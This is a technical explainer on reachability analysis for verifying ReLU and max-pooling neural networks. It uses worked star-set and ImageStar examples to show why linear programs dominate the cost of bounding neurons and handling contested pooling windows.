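# Linear programming as the bottleneck in reachability analysis of ReLU and max-pooling layers

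## What reachability analysis computes and where linear programs enter

Reachability analysis proves how a neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs, whereas ordinary testing runs the network on one input at a time. It starts from a set that may hold infinitely many inputs, passes it through the network layer by layer, and ends with a set containing every output the network could give for those inputs. If that final set contains no wrong or dangerous output, the network is safe for every input in the starting set.

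The usual example is an image classifier, a network that takes in pixels and returns a score for each possible label. Suppose it labels a photograph correctly, and an adversary can brighten or darken some of the pixels by up to a small fixed amount. We want to know whether any permitted change can alter the label. Random trials may find such a change, but they cannot prove that none exists, because they always leave infinitely many changes untested.

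In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write the question as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, the output f(x) must lie in a set Y. For the photograph, X holds every image within a distance ε of the original, and Y holds every list of scores in which the right label scores higher than all the others. Y is a region with flat sides, defined by one linear inequality for each wrong label. If ε limits each pixel separately, X is a box. The constraints on the input and output are then both linear, and the difficulty comes from the network's computation between them.

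The reachable set is the set of all outputs f(x) for x in X. A network is a chain of layers, so an analyst can build this set one layer at a time, using each layer's reachable set as the next layer's input set. The network is safe exactly when the last set does not intersect the unsafe region, which is everything outside Y.

Exact analysis computes the true reachable set. This requires a lot of computation for two common kinds of layer, ReLU layers, which replace every negative number with zero, and max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window of an image. Both can force the analysis to split its set into a growing number of pieces. Over-approximate analysis avoids splitting by keeping one larger set that contains the true one. If the larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe region, neither does the true set, so the analysis has proved the network safe. If they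 do overlap, the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that the network never produces, so the analysis has to return "unknown".

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a network is safe. Exact and over-approximate analysis are both sound, but only exact analysis is complete. However, the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) note in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that tools which are complete in theory sometimes run for days on small networks without a result.

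### Linear programs

A linear program (LP) maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Each constraint allows the points on one side of a flat boundary, and together they define a region with flat faces, called a polyhedron, or a polytope when it is bounded. As Lu and Yang (2025) explain in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, at least one optimal point lies at a corner of this region. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner, improving the objective as it goes. Interior-point methods instead move through the inside of the region, solving a system of linear equations at every step.

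*Optimization in Theory and Practice* (Wright, 2025) lists two ways a linear program can fail to have a solution. Either no point satisfies all the constraints, in which case the program is infeasible, or the objective can improve without limit. The objective cannot improve without limit here as long as the input set is bounded. Infeasibility is useful because we can test whether a set is empty by using a solver to check whether any feasible point exists.

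### Stars, zonotopes and ImageStars

To push a set through a network, one needs a finite description of it. The description at the centre of this subject is the star set, the set of all points

c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d.

Here c is a fixed point, the centre, and the columns of the matrix V are the generators, which are directions of movement from c. The entries of α, the predicate variables, set how far to move along each generator, and the inequalities Cα ≤ d limit the combinations of movements. Any bounded polytope can be written as a star with zero as the centre, the coordinate directions as generators, and the polytope's own inequalities as the constraints on α.

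A zonotope is a star whose variables are constrained only by a box, usually −1 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 for each j. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so a triangle can be a star but not a zonotope.

In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) define an ImageStar as a set whose centre and generators are images, with height, width and colour channels. Their running example is a 4 × 4 grey image in which the pixel in the first row and second column may change by up to 2 in either direction. The centre is the original image. The only generator is an image that is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else, and the only constraint on its predicate variable α is −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. If every pixel could change independently, the ImageStar would need sixteen generators and sixteen predicate variables.

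Stars and ImageStars are instances of one template and differ only in the shape of the array. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents them this way in describing the current version of NNV, the MATLAB tool that implements much of this work. The same template now also covers video and graph data.

Stars suit neural networks because of what happens in an affine layer, a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Applying the layer to any point of the star gives

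W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The result is again a star, with centre Wc + b and generators WV. The map does not change α, so the constraints Cα ≤ d stay the same. The computation is exact and uses only matrix arithmetic, with no linear program.

A fully connected layer is affine before its ReLU. Tran and colleagues prove that convolution, average pooling and batch normalisation are affine too, since each is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. The analysis runs the layer on the centre image as usual, and on each generator image without the constant. For example, one can apply a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1 in its top row and −1, 0 in its bottom row to their 4 × 4 example, moving two pixels at a time. Only the top-left window contains the pixel that can change, and the filter gives that pixel the weight 1. The new generator is a 2 × 2 image with a 1 in the top-left corner and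 zeros elsewhere, and α still ranges from −2 to 2. Average pooling over the same windows would put ¼ in that corner.

### One layer by hand

ReLU and max-pooling layers are not affine. To handle a ReLU, the analysis must determine whether its input is negative over the whole set, positive over the whole set, or takes both signs, which requires lower and upper bounds on that input. A small example shows how much computation these bounds take.

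Let the inputs be two numbers, x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 4. As a star, this set has centre (1, 2), generators (1, 0) and (0, 2), and constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. Let the affine layer compute

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 6 and z₂ = 4x₁ + x₂ − 11.

The centre (1, 2) maps to (−2, −5). The generators, mapped without the constants, become (2, 4) and (2, 2). In terms of the predicate variables, then,

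z₁ = −2 + 2α₁ + 2α₂ and z₂ = −5 + 4α₁ + 2α₂,

with α₁ and α₂ in the same box as before.

Over a box, the variables vary independently, so z₂ reaches its maximum when both are 1, giving −5 + 4 + 2 = 1, and its minimum when both are −1, giving −5 − 4 − 2 = −11. In general, the bounds on a coordinate of a zonotope are its centre value plus and minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries. Computing them takes a handful of additions per neuron. The same calculation shows that z₁ ranges from −6 to 2.

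Now add one constraint. Suppose the analysis is looking only at the part of the set where z₁ ≤ 0, which is one of the two pieces that exact analysis produces when it splits a set at a ReLU. Writing z₁ in terms of α turns this into α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. Recording the constraint is cheap too, since it adds one row to C and one entry to d. (For any half-space Hx ≤ g the new row reads HVα ≤ g − Hc.)

The bound on z₂ is another matter. The point α₁ = α₂ = 1, which gave the maximum, is no longer in the set, and the two variables no longer move independently. To find the new maximum one has to maximise 4α₁ + 2α₂ subject to the box and to α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, which is a linear program. With two variables it is easy to check the corners by hand. There are five of them:

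| Corner (α₁, α₂) | z₂ |
|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −11 |
| (1, −1) | −3 |
| (1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −3 |
| (−1, 1) | −7 |

The maximum is −1, whereas the sum over the box gave 1. The upper bound of −1 means z₂ is always negative, so its ReLU outputs zero. With an upper bound of 1, z₂ might be positive or negative, and the analysis would have to treat the ReLU as unstable, which requires another split or approximation.

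Ignoring the new constraint and keeping the old sum would still have given a sound bound, because the box contains the cut set, but the bound would have been looser. A tighter box would not have helped here, because α₁ and α₂ can each still take every value from −1 to 1 after the cut. The constraint only rules out certain combinations of those values. In later layers, the sum is therefore still valid and quick to compute, but it is no longer the best bound.

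A shorter calculation gives the same −1 without checking any corners. Doubling α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, doubling α₁ ≤ 1 and adding the results gives 4α₁ + 2α₂ ≤ 4, so z₂ ≤ −1. The multipliers, 2 and 2, solve a companion problem called the dual program. Wright explains that any permissible choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and that the best choice gives exactly the optimum of the original program. Finding the best choice takes as much work as solving the original program. Five corners are easy to check, but a box in a hundred variables has 2¹⁰⁰ corners even without further constraints, so in a real network a solver has to do the search.

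The starting set rarely requires linear programs. Bak and colleagues observe that most verification benchmarks specify the input as a box, with a range for each entry, so sums give the exact bounds for the first affine layer. ReLU and max-pooling layers then add constraints that tie the variables together, whether the analysis splits the set or encloses it in a larger one. After that, finding a neuron's exact range over a star generally takes two linear programs, one for each bound.

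Linear programs can also be used at the end of the analysis to check a classifier. For each wrong label, one program maximises that label's score minus the right label's score over the output star. The network is safe if every maximum is negative. With ten labels, this takes nine programs per star, which is few compared with the number used to bound the neurons.

### From polyhedra to stars

Earlier methods had a different bottleneck, the affine map. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, represented the reachable set as a union of polyhedra and computed it layer by layer. The result was exact, but there is no known efficient way to apply a general affine map in high dimensions to a polyhedron given by inequalities on x itself. The usual method is to list all the corners, map each one, and recompute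 the inequalities from the mapped corners. This conversion is slow, and every layer requires it.

*Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau et al., 2019) already used linear programming to bound every neuron in a layer, so that the analysis could skip ReLUs whose inputs were never negative. Tran and colleagues called finding these ranges "trivial", which may well have been true compared with the computation needed to map polyhedra.

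Later that year, *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, replaced the polyhedra with stars. Documentation on JuliaHub traces the star set to a 2016 paper by Duggirala and Viswanathan on verifying linear systems. With stars, neural network analysis could use the affine rule above, which reduces the slow step to a matrix product. On the ACAS Xu networks, a family of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, the exact star method ran on average more than 70 times faster than the polyhedron method.

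Mapping took little time, so bounding stood out as the slow step. Tran and colleagues cite bounding to explain why a rival method based on zonotopes was much faster than theirs. A zonotope yields its bounds directly, whereas their method has to solve linear optimisation problems for all n neurons of a layer, and these take longer in later layers as constraints accumulate. The current tool, NNV, still has this difference. Its *LP Solvers & Configuration* offers a choice of three solvers for star-based analysis and notes that the zonotope method needs none.

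Linear programs can be worth the extra computing time because methods that use faster-to-compute sets often fail to prove that a safe network is safe. In the 17 ACAS Xu tests that Tran and colleagues report, all on safe networks, the zonotope method proved safety in 5 and the over-approximate star method in 14. Tighter bounds explain only part of this gap, because the star method also encloses each unstable ReLU in a tighter shape than the zonotope method does. A star can use that shape only because it allows arbitrary linear constraints on α, and with those constraints, computing a bound takes a linear program instead of a simple sum.

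## Bounding a ReLU layer

A ReLU layer applies max(0, x) to each of its inputs separately, so the analysis can take the neurons one at a time. It starts from the star c + Vα, Cα ≤ d that the preceding affine layer produced. The input to neuron i is one coordinate of that star,

xᵢ = cᵢ + Vᵢα,

where Vᵢ is row i of V and records how far each predicate variable moves this neuron. In an ImageStar, every pixel in every channel counts as a neuron. A layer with n neurons takes n steps, each working on the result of the step before.

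### Two linear programs per neuron

The tightest pre-activation bounds of neuron i are the solutions of two linear programs, as Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, set out:

lᵢ = cᵢ + min Vᵢα, subject to Cα ≤ d

uᵢ = cᵢ + max Vᵢα, subject to Cα ≤ d

The two programs share a feasible region. Before any splitting, the programs for the other neurons in the layer share it too, and only the objective changes between neurons. The getRanges command in the NNV software computes these bounds for every coordinate of a star, according to NNV's *Set Types*. Large networks can have millions of neurons, and therefore millions of such programs.

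Once the bounds are known, there are three cases:

- If lᵢ ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and the star stays as it is.
- If uᵢ ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs zero over the whole set. The analysis replaces cᵢ and every entry of Vᵢ with zero and leaves the constraints on α alone.
- If lᵢ < 0 < uᵢ, the neuron is unstable.

(An implementer should note that NNV's *Star Set Reachability* describes the zeroing step as setting a generator column to zero. The generators are the columns of V, so zeroing a column would remove one variable's effect on every neuron. The step has to zero row i.)

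In the two stable cases, the ReLU is an affine map on the set, so the result is exact and needs no computation beyond finding the bounds. No single affine map reproduces an unstable ReLU, because its output is zero over one part of the set and equals its input over the other.

Tran and colleagues illustrate this in the ImageStar paper with a pixel whose value is x = −1 + α, where α ranges from −2 to 2. The two programs are trivial here, with the minimum at α = −2 and the maximum at α = 2. This gives l = −3 and u = 1, so the pixel is unstable.

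### Splitting the set

Exact analysis cuts the star in two along xᵢ = 0. Each piece gets one extra row in its constraints:

- the piece with xᵢ ≥ 0 gets −Vᵢα ≤ cᵢ
- the piece with xᵢ ≤ 0 gets Vᵢα ≤ −cᵢ

The piece with xᵢ ≥ 0 keeps its centre and generators. In the other piece, the analysis sets cᵢ and Vᵢ to zero, as it does for a neuron that is always negative. Both pieces are stars, and together they contain exactly the outputs the ReLU can produce.

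For the pixel −1 + α, ReLU splits the range of α at 1. When α is between 1 and 2, the output is −1 + α, which runs from 0 to 1. When α is between −2 and 1, the output is 0. The text of the ImageStar paper misprints the condition for the positive piece as α ≤ 1, the same as for the zero piece. It should be α ≥ 1.

Antal and colleagues extend the method to other activation functions made of straight segments. A leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ instead of replacing them with zero. The analysis makes the same cut, then multiplies cᵢ and Vᵢ by γ in the negative piece.

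Each piece goes on to the next neuron, which may split it again, so N neurons can produce up to 2^N stars. Tran and colleagues show in their star-set paper that checking safety then requires solving up to 2^N feasibility problems, one per star. Each star can gain up to N constraints, but its number of variables does not increase.

The true number of stars is usually far lower, because fixing the sign of one neuron often settles the sign of others. In the two-neuron layer from the previous section, z₁ = −2 + 2α₁ + 2α₂ and z₂ = −5 + 4α₁ + 2α₂ can each take both signs over the box, so two splits could give four stars. But where z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ is always negative, so both outputs are zero and no second split is needed. Where z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ranges from −3 to 1 and does split. That makes three stars:

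| Signs | Outputs (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ < 0 | the single point (0, 0) |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | the segment from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0) |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1) |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, so the worst case is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, stars. Tran and colleagues' analysis of one such network ended with 421 stars. On a harder combination of network and property, Bak and colleagues counted 484,555 paths, where a path is one pattern of signs across all the neurons and produces one output star. The number of paths depends heavily on the size of the input set. When a property covered the entire input space, their tool went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

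A split can tighten the bounds of later neurons in the same layer, so bounds computed before the split may be looser than necessary afterward. The algorithm in the star-set paper computes the bounds once, before any splitting, and uses them for every piece. In the example, it would therefore split the piece where z₁ ≤ 0 again, and one of the two halves would be empty. NNV's documentation recommends detecting empty stars early, which requires solving a linear program. The alternative, recomputing the bounds in each piece, also requires solving linear programs.

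Exact analysis can trace a failure back to the inputs that cause it, because splitting only adds constraints on α, and the same α still describes a point of the starting set. If an output star overlaps the unsafe region, the analysis adds the unsafe region's constraints to the star's own, then combines them with the original centre and generators. This gives every input that reaches the unsafe region through that star. In the analysis that ended with 421 stars, 60 reached the unsafe region, and Tran and colleagues recovered the complete set of unsafe inputs in about one second.

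### Two ways to test the sign

In exact analysis, whether to split depends only on which signs xᵢ can take. Bak and colleagues compared two ways of determining these signs, each using two linear programs.

One method, called Copy, makes two copies of the star, adds xᵢ ≤ 0 to one and xᵢ ≥ 0 to the other, and uses the solver to check whether each copy contains any point. If both do, the neuron counts as unstable, and if only one does, the neuron has a fixed sign. The other method, Bounds, leaves the star unchanged and solves for lᵢ and uᵢ.

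Copy classifies the pixel −1 + α as unstable because α = 0 satisfies −1 + α ≤ 0 and α = 2 satisfies −1 + α ≥ 0. Bounds gives the same result because the pixel's lower and upper bounds are −3 and 1. The two methods can give different results when a range only touches zero. If xᵢ runs from 0 to 5, both copies contain a point, so Copy classifies xᵢ as unstable even though the ReLU changes nothing and the set needs no split.

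Bak and colleagues timed Copy and Bounds on 180 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of ten minutes each, and Bounds was faster. On one network, proving that the system advises a turn when two aircraft approach head-on took 526 seconds with Copy and 232 seconds with Bounds. For another property, Copy finished none of the 45 networks within the limit, and Bounds finished three. The two versions explore the same paths, so the difference in time comes from the test itself. Copy only looks for a feasible point, which is easier than finding the best one and is all that exact analysis needs, but it has to duplicate the star and add constraints to it for every test. All the problems had only five inputs, and the comparison could turn out differently for stars with hundreds of variables.

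### Enclosing an unstable neuron in a triangle

Over-approximate analysis keeps one star instead of splitting it. A star is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and this limits how closely it can fit a ReLU.

Plot the output y against the input x for x between l and u. The graph is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then rises from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains this bent line is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides follow the graph and give the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The third side joins (l, 0) to (u, u). It climbs by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is u/(u − l), and its height at x is u(x − l)/(u − l). The triangle relaxation is therefore

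y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) proposed these constraints. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter.

The zonotope method has to use a parallelogram instead. It keeps the upper side of the triangle and replaces the two lower sides with a parallel line through the origin, which gives the bound y ≥ ux/(u − l). The parallelogram's area is −lu, twice the triangle's.

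To put the triangle into a star, the analysis introduces a new predicate variable β for the neuron's output. It adds three rows to the constraints, one for each side:

−β ≤ 0

Vᵢα − β ≤ −cᵢ

β − (u/(u − l))Vᵢα ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l)

It then sets cᵢ and Vᵢ to zero and adds a generator that is 1 at neuron i and 0 everywhere else, so that the neuron's output is β. Each unstable neuron adds one variable and three constraints. If all 50 neurons in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, a star with 5 variables and 10 constraints would have 55 variables and 160 constraints after that layer.

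For the pixel −1 + α, with l = −3 and u = 1, the upper constraint is β ≤ (−1 + α + 3)/4, or

β ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α.

The other two are β ≥ 0 and β ≥ −1 + α. The table compares the true output with the values these constraints allow.

| α | x | True output | Allowed values of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 only |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 only |

The triangle is exact at both ends of the range and loosest at x = 0, where the ReLU bends.

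The star-set paper states the third row's inequality correctly, but anyone coding from its pseudocode should be careful, because it gives the wrong right-hand side, ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l). For this pixel, that comes to −1.5 instead of 0.5, so β would have to be at most −1.5 + 0.25α, which is negative for every permitted α. Since β must also be at least 0, the star is empty. An empty star never overlaps an unsafe region, so the program could report that an unsafe network is safe.

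Unlike a split, a triangle leaves the bounds of the other neurons in the layer unchanged. Every α that the old constraints allowed still has at least one permitted β, so the new rows do not exclude any α. The analysis can therefore compute all of a layer's bounds from the incoming star, in any order or in parallel, before it adds any triangles. The star-set paper's pseudocode bounds each neuron after adding the triangles for the earlier ones, which gives the same bounds but makes the linear programs larger than necessary.

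Although the triangle is the best enclosure for one neuron, applying it to each neuron separately does not give the best enclosure for the layer. In the two-neuron example, setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −1. The triangle for z₁ allows y₁ to be 0, and the triangle for z₂, with bounds −11 and 1, allows y₂ to be as high as 10/12, about 0.83. The star therefore contains the output (0, 0.83). In the true reachable set, y₂ is positive only when y₁ is greater than 1. Even the smallest convex set around the three exact pieces excludes (0, 0.83), so the error comes from relaxing the two neurons separately.

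Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure how much such errors matter on image classifiers. They took the tightest convex relaxation of each layer, solved the relaxed problem to optimality, and looked for the largest pixel change they could prove harmless. Even so, the smallest change with which an attack fooled the network was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger. Some of that gap may be due to the attack missing smaller changes.

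### When the sign is enough and when the values matter

Exact analysis splits a star with the constraints xᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢ ≤ 0, which don't depend on the bounds l and u. For example, the pixel −1 + α splits at α = 1 whether its upper bound is 1 or 1,000. A loose bound can waste time by making the analysis attempt an unnecessary split, but the final set is still exact.

The triangle's third constraint uses l and u, so a loose bound makes the set larger. Suppose a rougher method had given u = 3 for the same pixel. The third constraint would become β ≤ (−1 + α + 3)/2, or β ≤ 1 + 0.5α. At α = 2 the true output is 1, but the star would allow values up to 2. At x = 0 the possible error would double from 0.75 to 1.5.

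The triangle's area roughly measures how loose the relaxation is. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the term relaxation error for the area between a neuron's linear constraints and the true ReLU graph. For the pixel, this area grows from 1.5 to 4.5 when u goes from 1 to 3. The star's constraint α ≤ 2 still cuts off everything beyond x = 1, which leaves an area of 3.5. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) also scores unstable ReLUs by triangle area, in a method that replaces exact ReLU graphs with triangles to keep its sets below a chosen complexity.

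Loose bounds do more harm when they make a stable neuron look unstable. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron's true output is always zero in the piece where z₁ ≤ 0. Keeping the old upper bound of 1 for z₂ there would add a triangle that allows outputs up to 0.83, along with an unnecessary variable and three unnecessary constraints.

The analysis then computes the next layer's bounds over this larger set, so they tend to be looser as well. Ehlers uses the same dependence to tighten bounds. The procedure starts with bounds from interval arithmetic, which are quick to compute, and builds a linear program for the whole network with a triangle at each ReLU. It then minimises and maximises the value of every node, and uses the tighter bounds to build tighter triangles. Repeating this can tighten the bounds further, but each additional round requires solving two linear programs per node.

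In either mode, the analysis can skip both linear programs for a stable neuron if a faster sound test establishes its sign. For an unstable neuron, over-approximate analysis has to solve both programs to get the smallest triangle. The ImageStar method quickly estimates the range of every pixel and solves linear programs only for those that are not clearly stable.

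## Bounding a max-pooling layer

Max pooling is harder to analyse than a ReLU, whose behaviour depends only on the bounds of a single input. Pooling compares the entries in a window, often 2 × 2 pixels of one channel, and all of them can change as α moves through the set. The largest entry at one point of the set may not be the largest at another, and the entries' separate ranges don't always show whether this happens.

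Many verifiers handle ReLUs well and pooling badly or not at all. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several tools whose developers worked out the theory for pooling but ran experiments only on ReLU networks. When Bai and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on networks with pooling, its branching search needed more than 13 GB of GPU memory or more than five minutes per image. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, a page in NNV's current documentation, states that max pooling "requires LP-based splitting or approximation", unlike convolution and average pooling.

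### Finding the entries that can be largest

The analysis handles a window in four steps:

1. Bound every entry.
2. Discard the entries that, given these bounds, can never be the largest.
3. If more than one entry is left, use linear programs to test which of them are max-point candidates, meaning that they are the largest for at least one point of the set.
4. If there is one candidate, copy its centre value and generator entries to the output pixel. If there are several, the window is contested, and the analysis has to split the set or relax the maximum.

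The 4 × 4 grey image from the ImageStar paper illustrates the first two steps. Its top-left window contains 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with α between −2 and 2, so the first entry ranges from 2 to 6. The highest lower bound in the window is 3, so any entry whose upper bound is below 3 cannot be the largest. This rules out 2 and 0, leaving 4 + α and 3.

For the third step, recall that entry i has the value cᵢ + Vᵢα. As Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, put it, entry i is the maximum exactly when its difference from every other entry is at least zero. Entry i is therefore a max-point candidate if some α satisfies

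Cα ≤ d

(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)α ≤ cᵢ − cⱼ, for every other entry j in the window.

This is a feasibility program, so it has no objective. In the example, 4 + α is at least 3 when α ≥ −1, and 3 is at least 4 + α when α ≤ −1. Each condition can be met, so both entries are candidates and the window is contested.

The linear program can rule out entries that comparing ranges would keep. Suppose a window contained 4 + α and 3 + α, with ranges 2 to 6 and 1 to 5. These ranges overlap, so neither entry can be discarded on its range alone. But the first entry is always larger by exactly 1, so the test for whether the second can be the maximum is infeasible. Entries can easily vary together because neighbouring pixels often depend on the same predicate variables.

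The test has to compare entry i with all the others at once. For example, suppose a window has entries α, −α and −0.5, where α ranges from −1 to 1. The third entry is larger than the first when α < −0.5 and larger than the second when α > 0.5, but it is never the largest of the three, because either α or −α is always at least zero. Separate comparisons would keep it as a candidate and cause a useless split.

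Ties also need care, especially after a ReLU layer, where several pixels in a window may be zero over the whole set. Each of these pixels passes the feasibility test, so a literal implementation would split the set into identical copies. The range test in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) settles a window only if one pixel's lower bound is strictly above every other pixel's upper bound. The test in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues) also accepts equality. Accepting equality is safe because a pixel that is never smaller than the others always equals the maximum, and it settles a window of zeros without any linear program.

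### Counting the programs

Finding the exact ranges of k entries takes 2k linear programs, and testing whether each entry can be the maximum takes another k. A 2 × 2 window therefore needs up to 12 programs, eight for the bounds and four for the tests. Overlapping windows can share the bounds of their common entries, but each window needs its own tests.

The bounding programs are optional in exact analysis, because the candidate test doesn't use the ranges. The ranges only help to discard entries early, which rough estimates can also do. As they do for ReLUs, Tran and colleagues first estimate the ranges without linear programs, using only the ranges of the predicate variables. They then test only the entries that could still be the largest. If m ≥ 2 entries of a window remain, the number of linear programs for that window falls from 3k to m. If only one remains, no programs are needed. For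 the 4 × 4 image with its four windows, this filtering replaces 32 bounding programs and 16 tests with two tests, both in the top-left window.

Tran and colleagues' published algorithm broadly matches this count. It searches for candidates once per output pixel, in a routine called get_localMax_index, but they do not list the routine's steps, so its exact count is unknown. If an implementation compares entries in pairs, it may need up to k(k − 1) linear programs for a window of k entries, which is 12 for a 2 × 2 window and 72 for a 3 × 3 window. The joint test needs at most 4 and 9, and gives a more precise answer.

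(The algorithm also pads the image with zeros before pooling. After a ReLU this is harmless, but if every real entry in a window at the edge is negative, the padding becomes the maximum. An implementer should check that the network itself pads in the same way.)

The saving matters because images are large. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding the exact range of every pixel in a 224 × 224 × 32 ImageStar would take about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per linear program. They describe this as one program per pixel, but that would take only 4.5 hours. Two programs per pixel, one for each bound, would take 8.9 hours, which is closer to their estimate. Even with the filter, their analysis of VGG19, a large image classifier, spent most of its time on the network's 5 max-pooling and 18 ReLU layers and very little on the convolutional and fully connected layers.

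Yang and colleagues avoid the linear programs by storing all the corners of the set. To check whether which of two entries is larger can change within the set, they compute the entries' difference at every corner and look for both signs. In the ImageStar example, the difference (4 + α) − 3 is −1 at α = −2 and 3 at α = 2, so the set must be split. The method is fast when there are few corners, but it also has to store how the set's faces fit together, and even a tetrahedron has 15 faces, counting its corners, its edges and the solid itself. A box in n variables has 2ⁿ corners, so the method suits sets with few dimensions, such as those in which an attacker can change only a few pixels.

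### Splitting a contested window

Exact analysis makes one piece of the set for each max-point candidate. In the piece for candidate i, it adds the rows

(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)α ≤ cᵢ − cⱼ

for every other candidate j, and copies cᵢ and Vᵢ to the output pixel. It can leave out the entries that are not candidates, since they are never the largest anywhere in the set.

The ImageStar example splits at α = −1. The output pixel is 4 + α where α ≥ −1, which runs from 3 to 6, and 3 where α ≤ −1. The other three windows each have one candidate, so the exact result for the whole layer is two ImageStars.

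In the worst case, every entry of every window is a candidate. If the windows measure p₁ × p₂ and the output image has height h, width w and nc channels, the number of sets can reach

(p₁·p₂)^(h·w·nc).

For the 4 × 4 image, this bound is 4⁴ = 256, but only two sets arise. Each output pixel of a pooling layer can split the set more ways than a ReLU can, but a pooling layer has fewer output pixels. On an image with N pixels, non-overlapping 2 × 2 pooling has N/4 outputs and produces at most 4^(N/4) = 2^(N/2) sets, whereas a ReLU layer on the same image can produce 2^N.

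As with ReLUs, splitting on one window can determine which input is the largest in another. Tran and colleagues' pooling algorithm finds the candidates only once, before any splitting, so it can create empty pieces, as their ReLU algorithm can.

### Relaxing a contested window

Over-approximate analysis keeps a single set and introduces one new predicate variable, β, for each contested window. The layer therefore adds at most h·w·nc variables. The output pixel becomes β, with new constraints that keep β at or above every entry and at or below the highest upper bound in the window. In the example these are

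β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3, β ≤ 6.

The published pseudocode adds k + 1 rows for each contested window, one for each entry and one for the upper bound. In the example, this gives five rows, including β ≥ 2 and β ≥ 0. Both follow from β ≥ 3, so an implementation can drop them to reduce the number of constraints in later linear programs.

Together, the lower constraints keep β at or above the true maximum at every point, and Ostrovsky and colleagues note that no valid linear lower bound can do better. All the looseness comes from the upper constraint, β ≤ 6. At α = −2, the true output is 3, but the pixel can take any value from 3 to 6.

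The true output, plotted against α, is flat at 3 until α = −1 and then rises to 6 at α = 2. Any straight line above this graph has to be at least 3 high at the left end and at least 6 high at the right end. The lowest such line joins the two endpoints:

β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α.

The graph bends upward, so it stays below this line between the endpoints. No other linear upper bound is lower at any point of the range. Replacing β ≤ 6 with this bound cuts the area of the relaxed region from 7.5 to 1.5.

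The table also includes the constraint that Ehlers uses for pooling in the verifier Planet. As Ostrovsky and colleagues state it, the output is at most the highest lower bound in the window plus the sum of every entry's distance above its own lower bound. In the example, this bound is 3 + (2 + α) = 5 + α.

| Upper constraint | Limit at α = −2 | Limit at α = 2 | Area of relaxed region |
|---|---|---|---|
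| β ≤ 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| β ≤ 5 + α | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| both of the above | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |

The same line works for any contested window. Let xf be the entry with the highest upper bound uf, let lf be its lower bound, and let us be the second-highest upper bound in the window. No other entry can exceed us, so the output is at most the larger of xf and us. That gives

β ≤ us + s(xf − lf), where s = (uf − us)/(uf − lf).

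Written as a row of the star's constraints, it is

β − sVfα ≤ us + s(cf − lf).

With uf = 6, lf = 2 and us = 3, the slope is 0.75 and the line is again 4.5 + 0.75α. Setting us to zero gives the upper side of the triangle relaxation, because a ReLU is the maximum of its input and 0. Ostrovsky and colleagues use this line alongside other upper constraints, while Xiao and colleagues use it as their only upper constraint. Each line replaces one flat-limit row, so it adds no rows to the star, but it requires lf as well as the upper bounds.

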